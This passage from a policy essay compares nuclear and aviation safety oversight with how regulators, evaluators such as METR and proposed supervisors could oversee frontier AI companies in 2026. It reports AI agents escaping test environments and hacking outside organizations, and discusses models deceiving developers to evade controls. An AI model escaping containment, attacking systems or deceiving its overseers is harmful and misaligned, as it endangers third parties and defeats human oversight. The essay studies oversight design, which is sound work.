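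| Body | What it could examine before an accident | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service | Any Air Traffic Organization record | Order a change, but it answers to the head of the FAA |
| NTSB | Some FAA reports; the shared database only for a specific airline accident | Recommend |
| NASA's confidential reporting program | 33 reports of close encounters near the airport from 1988 to 2024 | Send warnings |
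| Department of Transportation's inspector general | The FAA's programs, through audits | Recommend |
| Airlines and the Army | Mainly their own flights and reports | Change how their own pilots flew |

The Army could have reduced the danger without waiting for the FAA. Police and medical helicopter operators in the area generally prohibited their pilots from flying beneath airplanes on final approach, while some Army pilots occasionally descended to pass under them. But the Army had no authority over the route, and it did not know how often its helicopters came close to jets.

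So no body outside the FAA had both the duty to look for such a hazard and the power to make the FAA remove it. At Diablo Canyon, the NRC had both and used them to deal with the debris in the emergency pumps' pit. The Washington controllers had found a similar hazard, which would do no harm until something else went wrong. But they worked for the operator and could only ask their superiors to fix it.

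An outside regulator might still have failed, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse. But when the NRC overruled Michael Peck at Diablo Canyon, it at least gave him a written answer. The tower's working group spent years asking for Route 4 to be moved, and investigators found no written reply. If the FAA had been required to answer in writing, a named official would have had to explain why 75 feet of separation was enough.

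### The FAA's response

The FAA restricted helicopter flights around the airport immediately after the collision, which killed 67 people. On March 11, 2025, the NTSB urgently recommended keeping helicopters off part of Route 4 when runway 33 was in use. Three days later, the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts altogether, fulfilling the request controllers had first made about twelve years earlier.

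The FAA has since suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in most controlled airspace, as The Air Current reported in May 2026. It has also temporarily lowered the number of arrivals at the airport and begun using the software for spacing them. The FAA's audit of its helicopter charts, finished in November 2025, found discrepancies that local task forces are supposed to resolve.

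In December 2025 the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, announced a single safety management system for the whole agency. The FAA then reorganized and created a central office for safety management. The Eno Center for Transportation notes that the NTSB had not recommended such an office, and asks whether it will change results or only the organizational chart. Combining the FAA's data could make patterns like the one at Washington easier to see, but it would not create an overseer outside the FAA.

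The NTSB asked for further scrutiny from outside the FAA. It asked the Secretary of Transportation to set up an independent panel on the safety culture of the FAA's Air Traffic Organization, and the department's inspector general to audit the organization's safety management. The department agreed to a review of the safety culture, and the inspector general planned to begin the audit by September 2026.

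Thirty-three of the 50 recommendations went to the FAA. In May 2026 the agency said it had fully dealt with seven and expected to finish more than half by the end of 2027. In September the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses "unacceptable", according to *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026). The board uses that label when an agency disagrees with it, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long.

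The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and shows them in the cockpit. The NTSB's simulations suggest it could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The alarm they had went off about 20 seconds before, and did not give the helicopter's location. Homendy said in January that the board had recommended 17 times since 2006 that this equipment be required. The FAA declined in 2024 to add any such requirement. In May 2026 it promised to start writing rules on aircraft equipment, but in September the NTSB said the FAA still had not indicated whether those rules would require ADS-B In.

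Bedford told Reuters in July that the FAA could act without Congress but would prefer direction from it. The Senate had unanimously passed a bill on the subject in December 2025, but in the House it fell one vote short of the two-thirds needed under a fast-track procedure. The House passed its own bill in April 2026 by 396 to 10. In mid-September, Homendy and relatives of the victims were still pressing Congress to pass a law. The FAA does not plan to decide on a lasting limit for arrivals at the airport until it completes an analysis in 2027.

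## What public AI regulators can see and do in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organizations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model, Claude, had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By late September, Anthropic had reported a fourth case and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

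No government has inspectors stationed at these companies. The European Commission has broad legal powers over their models but only a small staff to exercise those powers. American and British officials mostly see what the companies agree to show them.

### The European AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and tell a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

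The office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Many of the rest do other work. The safety unit and the unit that handles compliance have 71 people between them and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, as reported in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would make about 111. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

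The summer's hacks are the first real test of these powers. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected any organization in the EU. As of December 6, it was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open in December or January.

The companies may have a good legal defense, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers such cases. But the act also requires suppliers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to do that. If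 the companies' reading prevails, the office will have only weak powers over how a model is developed, despite its strong powers over the finished model.

### The US center and the White House accord

The closest American counterpart is a small office in the Commerce Department. In the fall of 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million. Both figures are far below INPO's budget of about $110 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to establish the center in law, thinks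 it probably needs close to $100 million, FedScoop reports.

The center tests models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and, since May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Regulating them is not its job. In a March presentation, its parent agency, NIST (2026), listed five areas of focus for the center. Two concern adoption of American AI at home and abroad, one is tracking competition with China, and two concern security. The FAA has a similar conflict between capacity and safety.

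The center has also had an unstable year. Its director was fired within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). It still had not resumed publishing in November, when former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

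An executive order Trump signed on June 2 gave the main role in testing to other agencies. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs them to develop a classified test of how well models attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The order states that its section on these measures does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

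On September 29, after the hacks, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The accord calls for four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
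3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that hears from everyone else.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

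The layers resemble Diablo Canyon's overlapping quality and safety units. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, much as plant owners do through INPO. But the NRC's power to close a plant backed INPO, and the accord has no equivalent. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Associated Press found in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

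### State laws and the British institute

Two American states have gone further than the federal government in requiring companies to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator.

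California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that hacks a company without hurting anyone might not qualify. A company could be within the threshold while something was going badly wrong, as happened at Davis-Besse, where the rules allowed a leak forty times the size of the one beside the hole.

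Britain's AI Security Institute began without legal power to compel companies. It tests models that developers agree to share. Its budget is about $80 million a year, if the Associated Press's comparison is right.

| Body | How it gets information | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Legal demands, evaluations | Withdrawal of a model from the EU market; fine of 3% of turnover |
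| US center | Voluntary agreements | None |
| White House accord | Not yet explained | None |
| California | Mandatory reports | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Mandatory reports | Penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | None |

### Presence and access to data

None of these bodies has anything like the NRC's office at Diablo Canyon. The trade outlet Forkast lists visits to company premises among the AI Office's tools, but a visit is different from a permanent post, and the leading companies do much of their work in the United States. Voluntary testing before a release is closer to the NRC's inspections before 1978, when officials traveled to a plant, inspected it and left. Testers can discover what a finished model can do, but they are unlikely to see whether a company's engineers are ignoring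 alarms or whether a test environment set up last week is connected to the internet.

That limitation matters because the companies' known failures happened during testing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the New York Times found OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacks. An inspector who talked to staff every day might have heard those warnings, but could also have missed them, as the resident inspectors at Peach Bottom missed the sleeping operators.

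The AI Office has the strongest powers to obtain data. It can request documents and access to the model, and a company that refuses can be fined. On August 29 it sent requests for information to more than 30 suppliers, according to Forkast. But its officials have to know what to ask for, whereas a resident inspector at Diablo Canyon could walk over to the pit and look. The officials wrote to OpenAI about its agents in October, around three months after the company disclosed the breach.

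California can also learn something about models that companies use only internally, because its law requires large developers to send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in that use. But each company writes its own summary, and the state has no routine way to check it. The US center may know more about some models than California or the AI Office does, but only while the developers cooperate.

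Tips from employees could alert regulators to some of what they would otherwise miss, as a tip did at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. The AI Office has a channel for whistleblowers, and California's law protects some employees who report serious dangers.

### What happens to companies that report themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' hacks and may now be the first companies to face a formal investigation under the AI Act, which other companies will probably notice. Diablo Canyon's managers reported problems partly because they expected a heavier penalty if an inspector found them first. The AI Act requires suppliers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But its instructions for setting fines refer to how serious an infringement was, how long it lasted and what the company has promised to do, and not to who found the problem.

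The Commission could still fine companies less for incidents they disclose. It could still require them to explain the cause and fix it, as the NRC did, and save its largest fines for incidents that someone else uncovered. The threat of those fines works only if someone else might uncover an incident, which is unlikely without inspectors.

The state laws are clearer about the penalties for failing to report than about any rewards for reporting. The accord does not require a company to tell the government anything, and auditors under the accord report to the company's board.

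### Eleven days' revenue

The AI Act's maximum fine sounds severe. As a share of the year, it comes to:

3% × 365 days = about 11 days' revenue

A fine of 3 percent of revenue is still enormous by the NRC's standards. For Diablo Canyon, with yearly revenue of almost $1.6 billion, it would have been about $47 million, nearly a thousand times the $50,000 fine for the debris in the pit. The NRC's influence came from its power to keep a reactor shut, at a cost of $2.4 million a day, rather than from large fines. It could do this without first going to court or calculating turnover.

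A comparable power over AI would be to hold back a new model. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, and a new model would raise its revenue by a fifth:

maximum fine = 3% × $20 billion = $600 million

cost of delay = 20% × $55 million = $11 million a day

$600 million ÷ $11 million = about 55 days

The maximum fine on these numbers equals the cost of nearly eight weeks' delay. But a company that breaks the rules may not be caught or fined the maximum. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance of the full fine, the expected cost is $120 million, or 11 days' delay. The fine is also based on the previous year's turnover, so it is smaller relative to current income if the company is growing. If revenue has tripled since then, the expected fine is less than four days of current income.

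The calculation leaves out the harm a delay does to a company's competitive position, which could be worth more than the lost sales. It also assumes that customers keep paying for the older model. A reactor earns nothing while the NRC has it shut down, so each day of a shutdown costs its operator proportionally more than a day's delay costs an AI company. That difference might make a regulator more willing to hold back a model than to close a reactor. At Davis-Besse, the NRC hesitated to order a shutdown partly because the order was a drastic step. Delaying a model would inconvenience customers, but they would still have what they had the day before.

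The AI Office can order a model off the European market, and a company that does a fifth of its business in Europe would then lose about as much each day as in the example. But a company can release a model without the office's approval, and the office has to build a case afterwards. The American government has said that its voluntary testing program does not include an approval step, and neither California nor New York requires approval before a release. California's maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which the company in the example earns in about 26 minutes.

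Even the power to hold back releases would not have stopped the summer's hacks, because the companies were still testing the models. To prevent something similar, an official would need the power to halt a test or a model's internal use. A resident inspector at Diablo Canyon could do the equivalent by holding up a repair. None of the American or British bodies can stop either a test or internal use, and whether the AI Office could may depend on how courts interpret the research exemption.

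### Expertise, shared assumptions and money

Governments have trouble hiring AI experts. The opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs in recent years went straight into industry, and most of the people able to evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them. Most of the AI Office's safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which is useful for investigating a hack. The National Security Agency presumably has cybersecurity experts whom AI engineers would take seriously. The US center has lost both directors and staff.

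OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI's engineers may respect the center's work, but the company may also like having an evaluator that depends on voluntary agreements and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

The AI companies and their overseers have listed dangers but, unlike PG&E and the NRC, agree little on what would count as safe. The accord names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into systems they should not. The June order covers only cyber capabilities. Anthropic has warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu, while the administration's stated policy is to avoid "overly burdensome regulation". The minimum standards due in January may narrow the differences. However, each company will write its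 own, and standards they develop together could contain a shared mistake, like the one about boric acid at Davis-Besse.

The companies can afford to look for faults themselves. Diablo Canyon's quality and safety units cost less than 1 percent of its revenue. One percent of $20 billion in revenue is $200 million, twenty times the US center's yearly budget. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The companies may not spend the money this way, because the same investors are paying for faster growth.

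The number of companies is also manageable. Six signed the accord, and five let the US center test their models. If the AI Office's 71 people divided their time equally among 30 suppliers, each would get the equivalent of 2.4 people, close to the two or three resident inspectors at each nuclear plant in 1989. The office could give the few most advanced developers far more attention. It therefore has enough staff to give companies something like the attention the NRC gives plants, though it does not yet work as closely with them. The drawback is the risk of regulatory capture, since a small office would depend on the same few companies for access and might lose its best people to them.

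### Vetting models, regulating companies or doing less

In May 2026 the administration was considering a government review of new models before release, possibly run by intelligence and security agencies. Hatheway objected that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight, and that a review designed with the companies would not be independent. She wants independent research institutes, with their own money and computing power, to test models before and after release and publish the results. She compares AI with medicine, where companies must run clinical trials before selling a drug.

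Testing before release can stop a dangerous product from reaching the public. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in the spring because of what it could do in cyberattacks, and Hatheway argues that the public should not have to rely on an executive to make that decision. But a test assesses only one model at one moment, and unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model could escape the laboratory during testing and break into a hospital's computer systems.

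Others would regulate the company instead of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that rules should apply to the few companies that spend the most on AI research and should cover their conduct as a whole. Such rules could cover internal testing, security and how companies handle employees' warnings. The accord is a voluntary version of this idea, covering teams, auditors and boards. A House discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make parts of it compulsory by requiring outside audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

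This approach is closer to what the NRC did at Diablo Canyon, and the evidence from nuclear power favors it for failures that begin inside a company. It also requires more of officials, and after Davis-Besse even the NRC refused to look for early signs of bad management. A rule based on spending could miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply. An official who judges a company's conduct also has more discretion than one who runs a fixed test, and that discretion is part of what worries the third group.

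That group fears both cost and politics. According to EY's summary of the June order, opponents thought even voluntary testing might lead to mandatory reviews and might be risky for companies that declined, particularly with national security agencies deciding which models it covers. The AI industry is politically divided, and a power to delay releases could be used to punish a company that has annoyed the president. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes senior officials pressing the Commerce Department to deal with Anthropic in different ways. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might instead mute the center's findings to please the industry, although others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more money.

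Establishing the center in law would make it harder to abolish or redirect, as Transformer argues. In June, the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill to do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But legal status provides only some protection. Congress established the NRC as an independent commission, yet in 2025 a president told it which way to revise its inspections.

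The broader House draft would also override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed the override without the audits and incident reports, the United States would lose the only mandatory reporting it has. EY thought in June that Congress was unlikely to pass any sweeping AI law in 2026. A White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has been studying AI's risks and opportunities. It had 120 days to report (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its conclusions should come in early 2027, around the time the companies' minimum standards are due.

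## Evaluators inside AI companies: METR's access to Anthropic and the proposals to make such oversight permanent

The closest thing any AI company has had to resident inspectors came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a private nonprofit that tests AI models and studies the risks of building them. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff studied Anthropic's internal records to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical help to the European AI Office.

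If models help build their successors, new generations could arrive faster, leaving outsiders less time to notice a danger. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model can already be working on its successor while the public knows only its predecessor.

### What METR saw and found

METR's staff did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on staffing, computing power and employees' use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data, which also includes measurements from the main stages of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models,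 mostly for analyzing the data.

Anthropic could decline individual requests, but it cooperated more than METR expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. Because METR had the date when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, it could place models the company never released on the same timeline as those it sold.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. In METR's preferred analysis, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval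 of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. Both numbers could be right. Suppose that half of a project's time goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for training runs that AI doesn't shorten:

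1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) = about 1.8 times faster overall

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An evaluator who had only employees' impressions could have overestimated the speed-up several times over, so access to the company's data mattered.

The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of the conclusions matched his own but conceded that the redactions made them harder to verify.

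Anthropic's reason is serious, since a method for speeding up AI research could make every company's models more dangerous sooner. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR was also checking Anthropic's judgment of itself, as the NRC's engineers did with the operator's at Diablo Canyon in 1989. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. A private version, which METR read, was less definite. It put the central estimate of the speedup at just below 2 times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than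 "less than two".

The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

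At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published on November 5. On November 10, Anthropic amended its securities filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The order of events suggests that METR had some influence, but Anthropic was already close to saying that it had met the threshold.

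In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. METR has thus disagreed publicly with Anthropic more than once and still received deeper access the next time.

### METR and the resident inspectors

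METR's team was about the size of the NRC's at Diablo Canyon, but the terms were very different.

| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A plant cannot operate without accepting them | Anthropic invited METR and could decline requests |
| Duration | Years at one plant | Eleven weeks |
| Publication | The NRC publishes its inspection reports | METR publishes, but Anthropic can redact |
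| Sanction | Fines, delay and shutdown | Publicity |

METR's terms with Anthropic have been improving. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, though METR made small changes in response to the company's comments. For the study of research speed, METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

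Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, the team's six members have company computers, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Because they work in the building, the team members look much more like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

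The evaluators still have no power to make Anthropic do anything, whereas a resident inspector at Diablo Canyon could hold up a reactor's restart. If Anthropic ignored METR's advice or ended the arrangement, METR could only say so publicly. That might hurt a company trying to sell shares, but it would hurt less once investors got used to such announcements.

Voluntary access also skews the sample toward companies with less to hide, a problem the Berkeley study shared, so Anthropic's openness to METR is poor evidence of what evaluators would find, or be allowed to see, at a more reluctant company.

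### Supervision, and why banks may be the better model

Several proposals would make this kind of access permanent. Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) proposes giving it to government officials. Wills defines supervision as a legal right to almost any information the company holds, combined with discretion over what to examine and how to respond. Officials could read internal documents, attend meetings and question staff. They could forbid, delay or reverse the deployment of a model, or order changes to it. This power would have to cover deployment inside the company to be useful against accidents like the summer's hacks.

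A fuller version, called dedicated continuous supervision, specifies how often officials should check on each company and how much attention they should give it. Supervision is continuous when officials receive information all the time through regular reports, automated data feeds, routine meetings and unannounced questions, with occasional deeper investigations. It is dedicated when the same officials stay with one company long enough to understand its technology, habits and important people, whether or not they have an office on the premises.

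Bank supervision already works this way. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervisors spend most of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that large banks send. They usually start by examining how a bank manages its risks, and recalculate a particular risk themselves when the bank's own account looks inadequate or misleading. A supervisor of AI companies could likewise start with a company's safety procedures and rerun a safety test if the result was surprising.

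Nuclear inspectors need to be on site because much of what they check is physical. At Diablo Canyon, someone had to go to the pit to see the debris. A bank's business consists almost entirely of records and messages, which officials can read from anywhere. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, tends to station examiners permanently in banks, while British regulators tend not to.

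An AI company is closer to a bank in this respect. Its engineers write code, discuss it in chat channels and start training runs from a keyboard, and AI agents leave logs of what they do. METR reached its conclusions about Anthropic from records and interviews. If OpenAI's staff wrote down the warnings they gave before the hacks, an official with access to the company's messages could have read them remotely.

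Remote oversight has limits. Finance companies forbid employees to discuss business on private phones and email accounts so that supervisors can see the messages, but employees can still talk privately in person. Automated feeds work only for data in a standard form, and somebody has to choose what to count. The FAA had radar records of thousands of close encounters near Washington, but nobody routinely added them up.

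The cost would be manageable. Placing a team as big as the Federal Reserve's at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 90 to 120 people, about as many as the European AI Office expects to have in its safety and compliance units in 2027. Bank regulators usually charge banks for supervision, and AI companies could easily afford to pay for theirs.

A more general argument for spending this much on continuous supervision is that companies can learn to satisfy a fixed report without becoming safer, outsiders struggle to understand organizations this complicated, and a danger can develop between scheduled examinations. Many industries have these problems, but continuous supervision is worth its price only where an accident would do great damage and the companies are few, as in nuclear power, large-scale banking and, for now, advanced AI. Governments supervise reactors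 and banks this way, but that doesn't prove that it works, because they may do so partly because nuclear accidents and bank failures frighten voters. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors watched each bank closely and missed dangers that came from the links between banks.

### Outside evaluators with a line to government

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, doubts that the American government could do this work itself. It lacks the experts, and its departments are fighting over control of AI policy, so a capable team in one department could become useless if another department won. He proposes that the government instead back outside evaluators such as METR. A few of them would always be inside each company, reading its chat channels and logs and talking to its executives. They would also investigate accidents. Leicht complains that outside evaluators had six days to examine a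 recent AI incident and then had to explain publicly what the company had kept from them.

The evaluators could not give orders. If they saw something alarming, they would call a named official, who would decide whether to act. Leicht regards this as the least intrusive way to place people inside private companies, because it puts a layer between them and the government. It would also not require a new law at first. The White House would tell the companies what it wanted, and they would probably comply for fear of the consequences of refusing. Leicht admits that this is an objectionable way to govern and would prefer legislation, but doubts that Congress will act soon enough.

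The weakness of Leicht's proposal is that it relies on a phone call, and the response would depend on who answered and how that person felt about the company. At Diablo Canyon, managers could predict what would follow if they ignored a concern, because the inspectors' agency had a standing duty to act and established powers to do so.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed firmer rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law he outlined would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike a power over releases, these measures would apply while a model was still in the laboratory. To enforce the waiting period, the government would have to know when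 a company's researchers had started using the new model, the kind of date METR obtained from Anthropic. The evaluators and the power to delay would therefore depend on each other, as they did at nuclear plants.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, would be subject to this law and bear its costs, which makes the proposal more credible. But Anthropic already has evaluators inside, so the law would demand more change from its competitors, and that makes the proposal less credible.

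### Licensed verifiers and an industry body

Other proposals would leave more to the market. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, describes a group of plans in which a government chooses the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organizations to certify that companies achieve them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets". Its supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than any agency, and that competition would keep their standards up to date.

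The FRONTIER Act, which members of the House introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal officials. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot program in which the state can approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not give it complete immunity. A failed California bill would have gone further by protecting certified companies from some lawsuits. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

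The industry could also police itself, as plant owners do through INPO. Officials and commentators have discussed an AI equivalent of FINRA, a private body that American securities firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. FINRA's computers monitor every transaction in US securities markets for signs of manipulation. Under the AI version, companies would agree on minimum standards and use outside evaluators to show the government that they were meeting them. Leicht reports that many observers expect such a body either never to be created or to be weak, because it would have little power to enforce its standards and members who doubted the dangers would weaken them. Leicht still thinks embedded evaluators could be based at such a body if government guided it.

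Any of the plans would have two of the eight features from the nuclear cases, because there are few leading AI companies and they have the money to fix what inspectors find. The plans differ on the other six features.

| Feature | Government supervision | Leicht's embedded evaluators | Amodei's outline | Licensed verifiers | Industry body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous presence | Yes, often remote | Yes | Yes | Only if audits are continuous | Only if members agree |
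| Access to operating data | Legal right | Under government pressure | Legal duty to admit evaluators | What the audit requires | What members agree to share |
| Lighter treatment of self-reported problems | Possible, since officials choose penalties | No, evaluators have no penalties | Depends on the law's penalties | Depends on the overseers | Possible, but penalties are weak |
| Power to impose costly delay | Yes | No, only the government could act | Yes | Not by themselves | Little |
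| Expertise the operator respects | Hard to recruit | Yes, but few people | Yes, but few people | Probably | Yes, if members lend staff |
| An agreed model of safe operation | No | No | No | Verifiers might develop one | Members might develop one |

Government supervision and Amodei's outline are the only plans that include the power to impose delay. Outside evaluators have expertise, which is the scarcest resource. Officials could hold the powers while outside experts do much of the inspecting. The NRC and INPO divide the work similarly in the nuclear industry, although the NRC also has its own inspectors.

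### Capture

A supervisor who sees the same people every day, and uses wide discretion mostly in private, is at obvious risk of capture. Wills proposes a long list of remedies, many of them from banking. Supervisors would change companies at least every five years and wait several years before working for one they had supervised. Some would examine the same subject at every company instead of every subject at one. Several agencies would share responsibility, so a company would have to win over all of them. Outsiders, or a colleague assigned to disagree, would review each agency's work.

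Experience in nuclear power and aviation gives reasons to doubt two of these. Moving Michael Peck away from Diablo Canyon sooner would have removed a critic of PG&E. Frequent moves also waste what an inspector has learned, and an AI company may change its methods so fast that a newcomer never catches up. Overlapping bodies can help, as INPO did when it took its complaints about Peach Bottom to the company's directors. But several bodies had part of the information about the helicopter route near Washington, and none of them made the FAA move it.

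Examining one subject across all the companies looks more promising. A team that inspected every company's test environments could see which were connected to the internet, and would have less time to become attached to any one company. Bank supervisors used this approach more after 2008.

Companies could also capture outside evaluators. Leicht thinks that the danger is greatest now, because companies decide whether to let evaluators in, and that a government mandate would let evaluators be less friendly to the companies. Even with a mandate, evaluators would need an overseer, so the government would still have to hire some experts.

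### Companies that choose their own referees

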